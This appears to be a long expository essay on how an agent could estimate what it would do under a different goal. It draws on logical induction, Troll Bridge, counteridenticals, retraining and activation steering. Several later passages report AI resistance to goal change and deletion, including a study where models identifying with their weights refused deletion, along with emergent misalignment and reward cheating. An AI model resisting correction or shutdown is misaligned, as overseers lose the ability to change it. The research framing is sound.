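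Judged by the worlds Demski's agent considers possible, going right every tenth turn is a good policy, and no argument that uses those worlds will change its mind. But a factory could run it alongside an agent that always goes left, count the money, and keep the one that earned $10 a turn. The factory wouldn't need to suppose anything about what either agent would have earned by acting differently, though it would need to assume that next year's turns will pay like this year's. It could compare robots with and without a penalty in the same way, but to apply the results to this particular robot, it would also have to assume that deleting the robot's penalty would make it behave like those without one.

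## The view that the answer is an unfinished calculation to be estimated

Until the robot has worked out what it will do, it can suppose that it takes the shortcut without contradicting anything it knows. Taylor's nonrealist relies on this temporary ignorance. Other researchers think agents that reason about programs are normally in this position, because many calculations take longer than the agent can wait. On their view, logic fixes the answer to "What would I do under R?", and an agent that hasn't finished the calculation should assign probabilities to the possible answers, as it would to whether it will rain tomorrow.

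Suppose the delivery robot works in a park with thousands of routes. Its routine A returns an answer for the penalised goal within a second, because the penalty rules out most routes at once. Computing A(R) takes an hour, but an operator wants to know within a minute whether the answer will be "shortcut". The robot has the routine, the goal and the map, and lacks only computing time. It is therefore under logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about what follows from things one already knows.

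Standard probability theory does not allow this. If one sentence implies another, the second must be at least as probable as the first. If A(R) is "shortcut", that follows from arithmetic and the text of the program, so the robot would have to be as sure of it as it is of the arithmetic and the text. In *Logical Induction*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) offer what they call a partial solution.

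### Prices for unproved sentences

Garrabrant and colleagues treat a reasoner's probabilities as prices in a market. A share in a sentence is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if false. On day n, the reasoner sets a price Pₙ(φ) for each sentence φ, and anyone may buy or sell at that price. Meanwhile, a slow theorem prover keeps adding to a list of proved sentences.

A trader is a rule that sets how many shares of each sentence to buy or sell, given the prices so far. Its holdings have a value under each assignment of truth and falsehood that the proved sentences still allow. The trader *exploits* the market if these values rise without limit over time but never fall below some fixed loss. The *logical induction criterion* requires that no efficient trader exploits the market. A trader is efficient if its computing time on day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n. A reasoner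 that meets the criterion is a *logical inductor*.

A market that always priced "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents would fail the criterion. A trader could buy one share a day. It would risk only a limited sum before the prover reached the sentence, and would gain 50 cents a day after that. Traders can also profit without knowing which sentences are true. Suppose a trader buys ten shares of φ at 20 cents and ten of ψ at 30 cents, for a total of $5. Once the prover establishes "φ or ψ", the shares are worth at least $10, even if the prover never determines which is true.

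Traders must respond to prices gradually, without switching abruptly from buying to selling at some threshold. Otherwise no stable price could exist for the sentence "The price of this sentence today is below 50 cents", which is worth buying at 49 cents and selling at 50. Traders who respond gradually stop trading at some price in between. A logical inductor's prices for a series of such sentences, one for each day, approach 50 cents. The inductor also learns to predict its own current prices accurately, so a robot that reasoned this way could hold beliefs about its own beliefs without paradox.

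Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a computable logical inductor exists for any theorem prover of this kind.

### How the robot could reach 0.7

The inductor's other properties follow from the criterion, usually because some trader could make unlimited profits if one of them didn't hold. For example, the price of each sentence must eventually settle, since a trader could otherwise keep buying it when the price was low and selling it when the price was high.

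Prices can also become accurate before the prover finds a proof. For any infinite series of provable sentences that a computer can write down quickly, the price of the nth sentence on day n approaches $1 as n grows, however long the proofs are. If the robot visits a new park every day and A(R) is in fact "shortcut" in all of them, a logical inductor would eventually price "shortcut" near $1 in each new park, long before it could finish running A(R) there.

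Where there is no such pattern, the inductor learns frequencies. If late digits of π are hard to predict, its price for "The nth digit of π is a 7" is about 10 cents for large n. Similarly, if A(R) is "shortcut" in 70% of parks, and no efficient method can pick out a group of parks where the share is different, the price of "A(R) is 'shortcut'" in a new park approaches 70 cents. The prices of all the possible answers approach a total of $1, because the routine returns exactly one route.

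The robot can revise this estimate while A(R) is running, without ever having to suppose anything impossible. Suppose the routine begins by calculating whether a robot can take the shortcut's bends at full speed. The robot gives this a probability of 0.6. If the calculation shows that it can, the probability of "shortcut" will rise to 0.9, and if not, it will fall to 0.4. The average of these, weighted by their probabilities, is the robot's present estimate: 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.7. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a logical inductor's prices come to balance in this way, so that it doesn't expect its later estimates to be higher or lower on average. When the routine finishes, the estimate becomes 1 or 0.

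The theorems describe only the long run. Garrabrant and colleagues point out that if someone set all of an inductor's prices to 0 on the 23rd day and changed nothing else, it would still be a logical inductor. So no theorem guarantees that the figure of 0.7 is accurate in this park on this day. Their algorithm is also far too slow to use, and they offer it as an ideal to compare practical methods against.

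### Conditioning on an action the agent will not take

So far the robot has been estimating the output of A(R), which is not the computation that chooses its own route. It may also want to know what would follow if it took the shortcut itself, with its penalty in place. The obvious way to estimate this is with a conditional probability:

P(flowers survive | I take the shortcut) = P(I take the shortcut and the flowers survive) / P(I take the shortcut).

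As Demski and Garrabrant note, the conditional probability becomes 0/0 for an agent that is certain it won't take the shortcut. *Logical Induction* defines it as 1 in that case. This definition is convenient for proving theorems, but it means that every outcome, from the best to the worst, counts as certain for any action the agent is sure it won't take.

An agent that is only nearly certain it won't take the shortcut also has a problem. Suppose the price of "I take the shortcut" is 0.001, and the price of "I take the shortcut and the flowers survive" is 0.0009 when it should be 0.0001. This error of less than a tenth of a cent raises the conditional probability that the flowers survive from 10% to 90%. Garrabrant and colleagues give a case where an inductor that has not yet learned how "and" works prices a combined sentence at 0.12 and the condition at 0.01. The ratio is 12, so their definition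 caps it at 1.

A logical inductor provably remains one after it conditions on a sentence, as if the sentence had become a new axiom. This result helps little if the sentence is refutable, because the axioms then contradict each other. Once the prover has exposed the contradiction, no trader's holdings can be valued consistently. No trader can then count as exploiting the market, so any prices satisfy the logical induction criterion. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017), in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, acknowledge that it is unclear whether logical inductors have good beliefs about counterpossibilities.

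### Troll Bridge

Even with better prices, conditioning on one's own actions would still cause some errors. *Troll Bridge*, an essay that credits its results to Sam Eisenstat, describes an agent that wants to cross a bridge. A troll will blow up the bridge if the agent crosses for a bad reason, such as faulty logic. A safe crossing is worth 10, an explosion −10, and not crossing 0.

In the simplest version, the agent reasons in Peano arithmetic (PA), a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers, and the troll blows up the bridge if PA is inconsistent. The agent searches for proofs about what each action leads to and takes the one with the highest proved payoff. Let B be the sentence "If the agent crosses, it gets −10."

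1. Suppose that PA proves B and that the agent crosses.
2. The agent's program makes it cross only if PA has also proved that crossing leads to 10 or to 0.
3. PA has then proved two different payoffs for something the agent actually does, so PA is inconsistent.
4. The troll therefore blows up the bridge, and the agent gets −10.
5. So if PA proves B, then B is true.

The agent can carry out this reasoning within PA. By Löb's theorem, which also produces the five-and-ten problem, PA then proves B. The agent finds the proof and doesn't cross, although the bridge is safe if PA is consistent.

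An agent that relies on proofs has some reason not to cross the bridge, since it can't prove that its own logic is consistent. But it is certain that the bridge would explode if it crossed, when it should be unsure. It reasons as if crossing could make arithmetic inconsistent. *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* presents a similar choice without the troll, where one action yields 10 if PA is consistent and 0 if it isn't, and the other always yields 5.

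Now suppose the agent can weigh risks, and assigns probability 1 to everything it can prove and 0 to everything it can refute. It takes the action with the higher expected utility, except that it crosses if it is certain that it won't. This exception is a version of the rule about defying proofs of one's own choice, and it keeps the agent from dividing by zero. The troll now blows up the bridge only if the agent crosses because of the exception.

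Suppose the agent can prove that crossing leads to −10, and it crosses anyway. Since −10 is less than 0, it can't have crossed to maximize expected utility, so it must have crossed because of the exception. The troll then blows up the bridge, and the agent does get −10. Löb's theorem applies again, and the agent becomes certain that crossing leads to −10. If it had put a 1% probability on crossing because of the exception, it would have valued crossing at 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 10 = 9.8. According to the essay, the agent would refuse to cross even if an explosion took away only a millionth of a point.

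Experience does not protect a logical inductor from this argument. In another version of the problem, the agent faces the bridge repeatedly and sometimes crosses at random, and the troll punishes random crossings too. *Troll Bridge* reports, without giving the proof, that such an agent may cross successfully for a long time, getting 10 each time, but then finds the Löbian argument and stops crossing.

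One reader objected that the agent's reasoning is sane. If the agent crosses, it must have proved that crossing is a good idea, which amounts to proving its own consistency, and only an inconsistent system can do that. The reply was that the agent is like a chess player, who has to work out where a move leads before deciding whether it would be insane. A player who starts by assuming that only a mad version of themselves would make the move, and that this version would play the rest of the game badly, may reject a good move because of that assumption alone.

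This difficulty arises only when an agent uses such conditional beliefs to evaluate its own options. It does not affect an observer who only wants to predict the agent, and who is right to give crossing a probability near 0 because the agent won't cross. If the delivery robot asked what a counterpart of this kind would do at the bridge, "stay put" would be the correct answer.

*My Current Take on Counterfactuals* therefore proposes that agents shouldn't calculate counterfactuals from conditional probabilities, although the two should agree in situations that really arise. Otherwise, the essay argues, a bettor could offer the agent a set of bets that was sure to lose it money. At the bridge, an agent could have a separate counterfactual belief that crossing is worth 10, and a proof that crossing leads to −10 wouldn't have to change that belief. In the situation imagined in the argument, the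 agent could then still cross for a good reason, and the troll would leave it alone. So the argument for −10 fails, the proof doesn't exist, and the agent's conditional belief can also be that crossing is worth 10. The essay describes what such an agent should be like but doesn't construct one.

### Learning from runs with other goals

An agent might instead learn what follows from actions it doesn't take by studying versions of itself that did take them. Researchers have sketched how to train a logical inductor to do this. The method uses a single agent program and a sequence of goals, G₁, G₂ and so on, with one choice for each goal.

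1. When the program receives goal Gₙ, it considers each available action in turn. It tells the traders to treat that action as the one taken and lets them bet on what the world will be like, which gives it a separate set of prices for every action.
2. It uses these prices to calculate how well each action would serve Gₙ, and takes the best one.
3. In later runs, the program works out what it did under Gₙ and scores the traders on the bets they made about that action. Traders that bet well gain more influence over later prices.

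If some runs have goal U and others have goal R, the program will take paths in some runs and shortcuts in others, and the traders will learn about both. A run with goal U can then use the results of the R runs to estimate what would happen if it took a shortcut. The records also show what the program did when its goal was R, which is what the operator wanted to know.

The scheme's weakness is that bets about an action are never settled if the program doesn't take it. If traders wrongly predict that an action will be disastrous under every goal, the program never takes it, and the mistake is never discovered. The scheme therefore probably suffers from spurious counterfactuals. Demski's objection about tough flowers also applies if the R runs mostly took shortcuts in parks with tough flowers.

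### Agents that predict themselves along with the world

Unlike work on logical inductors, which reason about mathematical sentences, *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) extends the ordinary Bayesian theory of learning agents. A standard Bayesian agent has hypotheses about its environment and treats its own policy as something separate. The paper's *embedded Bayesian agent* has hypotheses about whole universes, each describing the environment, any other agents in it, and the agent itself, including how it learns. The agent predicts its own next action in the same way as its next observation.

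The agent's beliefs about itself and about the world can therefore inform each other. If it meets a copy of itself in a prisoner's dilemma, it cooperates, because its own decision to cooperate is evidence that the copy will too. Meulemans and colleagues accept that this is evidential decision theory, and argue that it is rational for agents that are part of their world.

Meulemans and colleagues show that the agent's predictions converge to the true probabilities if its hypotheses include the universe it is really in, a condition called a *grain of truth*. This holds even when other agents keep learning and the future doesn't resemble the past. The condition is hard to meet because the agent's hypotheses must cover other agents whose hypotheses in turn cover the agent. They meet it with a mathematical device called a reflective oracle. They also give simpler universes more weight at the start.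 A universe with two similar agents takes less information to describe than one with two dissimilar agents, so their agent initially expects some similarity between itself and others.

Converging predictions do not guarantee good answers about actions the agent avoids. Suppose the delivery robot starts out thinking it is equally likely to be in either of two universes. In the first, it always takes the path. In the second, it takes the shortcut half the time. After it has taken the path on five deliveries, the probability of the second universe is 1/33, and the robot expects to take the shortcut next time with probability 1/66. That is an excellent forecast if the first universe is the real one. But if the robot asks what would happen if it took the shortcut, it must rely entirely on the second universe, the only one where it ever does so. If that universe also has tough flowers, the robot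 will conclude that the shortcut does little harm, and more trips along the path won't correct that conclusion.

The main result about behaviour has the same limitation. Meulemans and colleagues prove that a group of embedded Bayesian agents whose hypotheses have a grain of truth will come close to a *subjective embedded equilibrium*, where each agent's policy is the best one according to its own beliefs, which may be false about the consequences of actions nobody takes. In the stricter *embedded equilibrium*, each agent's policy has to be best given how similar the agents really are. What actually happens doesn't determine how the others would behave if an agent took an action that never occurs. A dependency distribution has to specify how the others' behaviour is related to the agent's own, even for actions that are never taken, and the agents can't check that part of it by observation.

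A change of goal also takes the robot off that path. Some of the universes it considers may contain a robot with goal R, and it can look at what that robot does. But once the robot learns that its own goal is U, it rules those universes out, and the convergence result doesn't apply to them.

### When nothing corrects the estimate

The most serious objection to estimating what one would do under another goal is that an agent that never has that goal may never find out whether its estimate was right. A weather forecaster who gives a 70% chance of rain soon learns whether it rained, but a robot that always has goal U could be wrong about its counterpart with a different goal for as long as it operates. Similarly, the five-and-ten agent never took the ten, so it never found out whether it was right about what would happen if it did.

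The objection is weaker when the robot can finish running A(R). It doesn't need goal R to do so, and the output shows whether 0.7 was a sensible estimate. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a logical inductor's average error approaches zero over any series of questions where an efficient program can work out each answer before the inductor has to estimate the next. A robot that estimates A(R) every morning and completes the calculation every night meets this condition.

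Without such feedback, even a good reasoner can look bad. Garrabrant and colleagues describe sentences grouped in clusters of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on. A single digit of π, too far out to calculate, determines whether all the sentences in a cluster are true or all are false. A probability of 50% is right for each sentence, but after a billion sentences in a row turn out to be true, the reasoner's record looks terrible. The robot would be in a similar position if its answers for a thousand parks all depended on one unfinished calculation.

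The objection applies fully to a trained network whose goal nobody can separate from the rest of the network, because then there is no A(R) to run.

One remedy is to occasionally give the robot goal R and record what it does. If engineers do this at random on 1% of deliveries, 1,000 deliveries provide ten trials. If the robot actually takes shortcuts 70% of the time under R, an estimate from ten trials has a standard error of about 14 percentage points. Reducing that to 5 points would take about 84 trials, or 8,400 deliveries. The robot would also have its usual reason to resist a change of goal.

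The trials may also fail to show how a robot that will always have goal R would behave, because a robot that expects to get its penalty back may behave differently. Engineers who want to know this have to keep the robot from learning that the change is temporary, or calculate how much that knowledge affects its behavior.

Some goals are too dangerous to try out. *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* gives the example of a world-destroying button, which an agent forced to explore at random would eventually press. The essay favors agents that experiment only when they expect the information to be worth the risk. This is safer, but such an agent may never test its belief that an action is catastrophic. An operator who asks what a penalty is preventing may be asking about an action of this kind.

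### What past behaviour leaves open

If nobody can safely run the counterpart, an observer might try to predict what it would do from records of the agent's past behaviour. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) calculate how much an observer can infer from such records when the agent's goal stays the same and its surroundings change. They assume that the agent chooses what its internal model of the world predicts will be best, and that this model is correct about the effects of every decision in the original environment. The observer sees the agent's decisions and their results, but not its model.

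In the main example, an AI system chooses between treatments 0 and 1, and a good outcome is worth 1. The patients it will treat take another drug that holds their blood pressure at a certain level. In the existing records, 40% of patients have that level naturally. All of these patients do well on treatment 1, and half do well on treatment 0. The records don't show what the system believes about how the other 60% would respond if a drug changed their blood pressure.

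| | Lowest value the system could expect | Highest value the system could expect |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment 1 | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| Treatment 0 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

The lowest value comes from assuming that the treatment helps none of the other 60%, and the highest from assuming that it helps all of them. The system's preference for treatment 1 over treatment 0 could therefore be as low as 0.4 − 0.8 = −0.4, and its preference for treatment 0 over treatment 1 as low as 0.2 − 1.0 = −0.8. Since both figures are negative, the observer can't rule out either choice. Bellot and colleagues prove that these limits are exact. For each treatment, some internal model fits all the records and makes that treatment the better one.

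If more of the original patients had the relevant blood pressure, or if the observer had records from several environments, the ranges would be narrower and might exclude one of the treatments. But Bellot and colleagues prove that if the agent learns only that something about its surroundings has changed, and not how, no amount of data from the original environment can rule out any decision.

They also consider an observer who isn't sure of the agent's goal. Suppose the system pursues its own notion of health, and whenever the recorded measure shows a good outcome, there is at least a 90% chance that the outcome is also good by that notion. The two lower limits then fall from −0.4 to −0.64 and from −0.8 to −0.82. If the observer knows nothing about how the recorded measure relates to the system's goal, both limits fall to −1, and the records are no help.

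These results are less discouraging for an operator who specifies the new goal and keeps the environment the same. Bellot and colleagues' assumptions imply that the agent's model is correct about what each decision does in that environment. If the records include R for every route, the operator can work out which route an R-maximiser with the same model would choose. But this requires records of every decision, and Bellot and colleagues assume that the agent has sometimes tried each one. If a penalty has always kept a robot on the path, there is no record of what happens when it takes the shortcut.

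## What stays the same when the goal is changed

An operator who asks what the robot would do with goal R, other things being equal, has to decide which other things to hold fixed. People make the same decision, usually without noticing, whenever they say "If I were you".

### "If I were you"

A counteridentical is a counterfactual whose "if" clause identifies one thing with another. Most philosophers follow Saul Kripke in holding that one thing could not have been another. On this view, "I am you" is impossible, and closest-world semantics makes every counteridentical trivially true. Kocurek argues in *Counteridenticals* that these conditionals are not trivial and don't behave like plain identity claims.

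Suppose Alice is running for mayor and asks for Beth's vote by saying, "If I were you, I would vote for me." If she instead says, "If I were you, I would vote for myself," she is telling Beth to vote for Beth. But if the "if" clause meant only that Alice and Beth were one person, "me" and "myself" would both refer to that person, and the two sentences would mean the same thing. "If I were you, you would be me" also sounds false, although identity holds in both directions.

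Counteridenticals, such as "If I were you, I would bet on that horse", are probably not just loose talk. People do use trivial sentences loosely, as when they say "If you lose, you lose" to mean "Stop worrying", but the nonliteral meaning usually disappears when the speaker expresses doubt. "I doubt that if you lose, you lose" sounds odd, while "I doubt that if I were you, I would bet on that horse" sounds fine. "If A were B" also doesn't always mean "if A were in B's position". If Earth were Jupiter, it would be hundreds of times bigger, but moving Earth to Jupiter's position wouldn't make it grow. Impossible worlds would allow some counteridenticals to be false, but they don't explain why "me" and "myself" can refer to different people in these sentences.

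Kocurek's own account develops a suggestion of David Lewis's. Lewis held that nothing exists in more than one possible world. "Alice could have been tall" is true because some world contains a tall person who resembles Alice closely enough to be her counterpart. Which resemblances count depends on the context, and a single sentence can use several. Kocurek marks them with numbers:

(I₁ = you₂) > (I₁ votes for I₃).

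The sign > stands for "if … were the case, … would be the case". The number 1 picks out someone with Alice's preferences, 2 someone with Beth's vote, and 3 Alice as a candidate. The sentence is true if, in the closest worlds where someone with Alice's preferences has Beth's vote, that person votes for the candidate Alice. "Myself" must take the same number as the subject, so the sentence with "myself" ends with "I₁ votes for I₁". To find the numbers, Kocurek suggests filling in what the speaker left out, as in "If I, with my preferences, were you, as a voter…"

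This account makes identity contingent. Kocurek accepts that Aristotle might not have been Aristotle, though he would still have been identical to himself. Many philosophers won't accept that. But Deigan, in *Counterfactual Double Lives*, shows that the doubling also happens when the "if" clause is plainly possible. A criminal can say, "If I were a police officer, I would arrest me." The criminal could have joined the police, and appears in the imagined scene as both the officer and the person under arrest. The delivery robot could likewise say, "If I had no penalty, I would overtake me." Both robots in that scene have the same motor and garden, but only the one being overtaken has the penalty.

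A world can also contain more than one candidate for being "me". Lewis gives the example that he might have been either the first-born or the second-born of twins, which are two possibilities within one world. Similarly, a factory might build two robots without penalties, one with this robot's body and one with its map. Even with a complete description of that factory, the robot would not know which of them to ask about.

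### A self put together from chosen traits

In *Counteridenticals and dream reports*, Kauf imagines that you and I are shopping for a dress. I like the blue one but can't afford it, and you can afford it but prefer the red one. Neither of us will buy the blue dress, yet I can truthfully say, "If I were you, I'd buy the blue dress." The buyer I am describing has my taste and your money, so nobody could have predicted the purchase by watching either of us shop.

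Unlike Kocurek, Kauf takes "you" in "If I were you" to stand for a set of your relevant properties, which the sentence gives to an imagined version of me. This explains why "If you were me" describes a different imagined person, a version of you with my properties. Kocurek's objection to such accounts is that people say "if I were rich and clever" but not "if I were rich, clever and you", which suggests that "you" isn't functioning as a description. The robot doesn't need to choose between the two accounts, because on both, the context has to supply the traits.

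How much transfers varies from case to case. In the advice about the dress, only your money does. Kauf's example from when Merkel was chancellor, "If Paula were Angela Merkel, she'd be the chancellor of Germany", stays true even if nearly everything about Merkel transfers. Listeners also fill in traits by default. If I say that I would travel the world and enjoy it if I were Merkel, someone may object that Merkel hates travelling.

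Kauf's closest example to the robot's question is "If Peter weren't Peter, the situation would have escalated." We imagine Peter without his calm, or whatever else kept the peace, and otherwise much the same, rather than a Peter who isn't himself. "If I didn't have my penalty" also removes one trait and keeps the rest, but the rest may include things that the trait produced. Suppose the robot has deleted every route through flowers from its map to save memory, because it never uses those routes. A counterpart that maximises R takes the path if it keeps this map, but takes the shortcut if it has the full map. Both counterparts are "me with a different goal", so the phrase doesn't determine an answer unless we also specify the map.

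### How far back the change goes

The map raises a question about history, because the robot would not have deleted those routes if it had never had the penalty. Lewis's usual way of reading counterfactuals excludes *backtracking*, which is reasoning from a supposition to the earlier events that would have led to it. In a standard example from the philosopher P. B. Downing, Jim and Jack quarrelled yesterday, and Jack is still angry. If Jim asked Jack for help today, Jack would refuse. But Jim is too proud to ask for help after a quarrel, so if he asked, there would have been no quarrel, and Jack would help. The second argument backtracks. Lewis thought people can reason this way in special contexts but normally keep the past as it was.

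The two readings lead to opposite answers in the garden example. Suppose the designers wanted to protect the flowers and had two ways to do it. Let C be 1 if they chose a penalty and 0 if they chose a fence, and let F be 1 if there is a fence.

- λ := C
- F := 1 − C
- Route := "shortcut" if λ < 3/7 and F = 0, otherwise "path"

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that in systems of equations like this, the right-hand side determines the left but not the other way round. In fact C is 1, so there is a penalty and no fence. To suppose that λ is 0 without backtracking, the robot replaces the first equation with λ = 0 and leaves C alone. There is still no fence, so the answer is "shortcut". If the robot backtracks, it infers from λ = 0 that C was 0. In that case the designers built a fence, so the answer is "path".

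Banning backtracking doesn't remove the fence in every case. If the designers finish the robot first and put up a fence only if it has no penalty, then the fence is an effect of leaving the penalty out. There would be a fence if the penalty had been left out at the factory, but not if someone deleted it this morning, because nobody would have had time to build one. So we need to specify when the change happens as well as which traits the robot has.

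An operator who is about to delete the penalty should assume that the change happens at the moment of deletion and that everything before it stays the same. Backtracking would be a serious mistake, because it would mean relying on a fence that doesn't exist. A manufacturer reviewing whether penalties were worth fitting should place the change at the design stage and work out what would have followed. The manufacturer might find that the penalty saved the price of a fence and made no difference to the flowers.

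Backtracking is appropriate for gathering evidence. An insurer who learns only that a robot in an unfamiliar garden has no penalty can reasonably infer that the garden probably has a fence. Demski's agent instead used this sort of inference to make a choice. It went right because going right suggested that it lived in a wonderful world.

### Training the penalty away

Training adjusted the network's weights to raise the combined score R − λP, so the penalty may have influenced all of them, and the trained network has no separate line of code for it. Engineers can train another network without the penalty or try to alter the existing network's internals.

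Researchers who retrain a model have to say what they are holding fixed. *Who Gets Credit or Blame?* (2025) tests what a stage of training contributed by returning to the last copy of the network saved before that stage, skipping the stage, and running the next one with the same data and settings. This applies the rule against backtracking to training. Some details still have no obvious right answer. When the method skips single updates in the middle of a run, the learning-rate schedule advances as if they had happened, but the running record of recent updates does not.

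*What If This Source Had Never Been Used?* (2026) gives a stricter definition for image generators. The counterfactual model is what the same training procedure builds from the remaining data with the same random choices, though the contents of each training batch may change. If T is the robot's training procedure and ξ (xi) the random choices, the actual network is T(U, ξ) and its counterpart is T(R, ξ). The paper also shows how to build generators from which engineers can remove a data source exactly, without retraining. Engineers have to design the model for this from the start, and a source of pictures is probably easier to keep separate than a penalty that affects the score of every action.

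Fixing ξ makes the answer definite, but perhaps not very informative. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) points out that training twice on identical data can produce different models. It treats the result of training as a probability distribution and examines how the whole distribution would change if the data were different. In a small curve-fitting task, removing one example barely moved the average prediction but made the retrained models disagree much more. An average over retrained robots could hide such a change.

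The distribution doesn't determine what would have happened to this particular robot. *Counterfactual World Models* (2026) proves that two models can agree on how likely every outcome of every action is, and still disagree about what would have happened in a given case. Suppose half of all robots take the shortcut whether their makers train them on goal R or on a slightly different goal. The random choices that produce a shortcut-taker under one goal might also produce one under the other, or might produce a robot that avoids the shortcut, and the percentages would be the same either way. An engineer who kept a record of ξ could find out what would have happened to this robot by rerunning its training with the other goal. But if a trivial change to ξ would reverse the result, the percentages are the better guide to what a retrained robot will do.

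How much retrained copies of a model differ depends on what one measures. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) trained five copies of each model on the same data, changing only the random seed. Every model became more harmful than the original, but harmfulness scores varied between copies, in the most extreme case from 0.73 to 0.82 for a small Llama model. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), three copies of a model all reasoned in Greek, as intended, and at about the same length, but the share of questions on which a copy never gave its answer in the requested form ranged from 3% to 41%.

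*Why2Speak* (2026) is more directly relevant to a change of goal because it compares a reward for accuracy with a reward for faithful reasoning, using three training runs for each. It measures a "dependence gap", which is meant to show how much behaviour depends on reasoning.

| Reward | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | +0.046 | −0.070 | +0.110 | +0.029 |
| Faithfulness | +0.080 | +0.110 | +0.063 | +0.084 |

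The averages differ by about 0.06, but the accuracy runs alone span 0.18, so anyone who had trained only one agent with each reward could easily have concluded that changing the reward had the opposite effect. *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?* (2026) reports that models' willingness to disclose failures varied far more between runs than their ability did, even when the runs continued from the same partly trained model.

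Some results are more reassuring. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026), models trained on a narrow set of bad examples came to behave badly in general, and the amount of bad behaviour was similar under different learning schedules. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, found that larger models trained from different seeds grew more alike again late in training, while smaller ones never did. The study compared the models' text predictions, so it doesn't show that their goals would converge too.

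#### What an earlier goal leaves behind

If engineers continue training the existing robot on R alone, rather than starting again from nothing, the result may differ from a robot that never had the penalty. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained over a hundred agents to find coloured shapes in mazes, most of them on one goal and then on another. When the agents had to choose between two objects, their preferences were fairly consistent. A single score for each object predicted which one an agent would choose more often in about 90% of held-out pairs. Values from the first stage of training persisted after the second, even for features that the second goal didn't have.

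A simplified version of their model shows how this can happen. Suppose training raises the value of each of the goal's features equally until the goal as a whole is worth 2.

| Training | Red | Cross | Ring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red ring only | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Red cross, then red ring | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 |

After the first stage, the second agent values red and crosses at 1 each. A red ring is therefore already worth 1, and training adds only 0.5 each to red and ring. Both agents now value a red ring at 2, so they would look the same on their latest task. But if they chose between a black cross and a black ring, the first would pick the ring and the second would pick the cross.

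Brown and Young trained each agent only once, so they can't separate these effects from chance for any single agent. A version of their model that left out the order of the stages also did nearly as well as the full model. Still, an operator who wants to know what more training would do to this robot should not rely on a robot that has only had goal R.

### Altering the network from inside

The alternative is to leave the weights alone and change the network's activity while it runs. Researchers compare the activity when a model shows some behaviour with the activity when it doesn't, and call the average difference a direction. Adding the direction often strengthens the behaviour, and removing it often weakens it. If a network had a direction for caring about damage, removing that direction would be the nearest thing to deleting the penalty from the code.

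Some directions stay nearly the same when the reward changes. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) compares a model before reinforcement learning with two trained versions, one of which had been able to cheat for reward. The directions for three concepts were almost identical in all three models, with cosine similarities of at least 0.99, where 1 means the same direction. But *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) reports a direction that did not transfer between sibling models. A model misaligned by training on bad medical advice behaved better when its own "misalignment" direction was removed, but worse when the direction removed came from a sibling trained on insecure code.

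Even a steering direction that produces the intended behaviour may also produce other behaviour. In *Behavioral Couplings*, Hahm, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained a model on documents about a fictional character who explains science like a rubber duck and discourages human friendships. After training, the model did neither. When they steered it towards the duck style, it used the style in every answer, and at some settings it also discouraged friendships in up to 70% of answers to questions about them. When they removed whatever the duck direction shared with the direction for discouraging friendships, the rate still reached 60%. Steering did not have this effect on a model that had not been trained on the documents.

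If the robot's training had linked flowers with pets, switching off its concern for flowers could make it careless around dogs. Whether that carelessness counts as part of removing the penalty is the same problem that Peter's calm raised, and here the answer depends partly on the method used. *SteeringSafety* (2025) reports that two methods for reducing one type of false statement in the same model had opposite side effects on another type.

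Matching behaviour also doesn't show that an intervention has changed the right thing. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) compares steering with a precise edit to the part of a network that stores the current step of a calculation. Steering produced the intended next step in 64% of new cases, not far below the precise edit's 80% agreement. But the change it made inside the network was more than twice as large and pointed mostly in a different direction, with a median cosine similarity of 0.25. Finding information in a network doesn't show that it affects behaviour either. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026), changing an agent's written reasoning strongly redirected its preferences. Editing a hidden representation that predicted the agent's decisiveness had much less effect.

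For a trained robot, a batch of retrained twins is better evidence than a single steered copy, provided the engineers say whether the penalty was absent from the start or removed later. Steering can still help show whether the robot's behaviour depends on a particular direction.

### Whether it would still be the same agent

Someone could object that a robot with goal R wouldn't be this robot at all. On Kocurek's account, facts about identity are facts about roles, so whether it would be the same robot depends on which role matters in the context. It would be if the role is delivering parcels in this garden, but not if the role is sparing the flowers.

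An agent's view of its identity can affect what it does. In *The Role of Self-Concept in Language Models*, Hao and Ho (2026) trained copies of five language models to say that "I" refers to their weights, the running process, the model family, their goal or their preferences. The training answers contained no wishes or value judgements. If someone replaces a model's goal, a model that identified with that goal counts as a different individual, while one that identified with its model family remains the same individual.

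Hao and Ho then asked the models whether they would approve various changes. Models trained to identify with their weights rejected the deletion of those weights 45 percentage points more often than the original models did. Models trained to identify with their goal rejected a new goal only 8 points more often, but when these models ranked what a second deployment should inherit, they put the goal first 46 points more often. Most models also became more willing to give up things they did not identify with. An engineer who wants to change a model's goal therefore has a reason to care what the model identifies with.

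That is a reason to care about identity when predicting how a model will respond to a proposed change, but it doesn't affect the prediction of what the changed agent would do. Given the robot's map, body, garden and history, the R-maximiser takes the same route whether or not we call it the same robot. A robot like the realistic agents of Everitt and colleagues doesn't need to settle whether it would still be the same robot either, because it would object to losing its penalty exactly as much as to being scrapped and replaced by a different robot with goal R.

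## When the agent and its hypothetical version reason about each other

So far, the R-maximiser's route has depended on its map, its body, the garden and its history. It could also depend on what the penalised robot would do, for example if R rewarded avoiding whichever gate that robot would use. If the penalised robot's choice also depends on the R-maximiser's, each has to predict the other's choice.

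### One extra run, or a run that never ends

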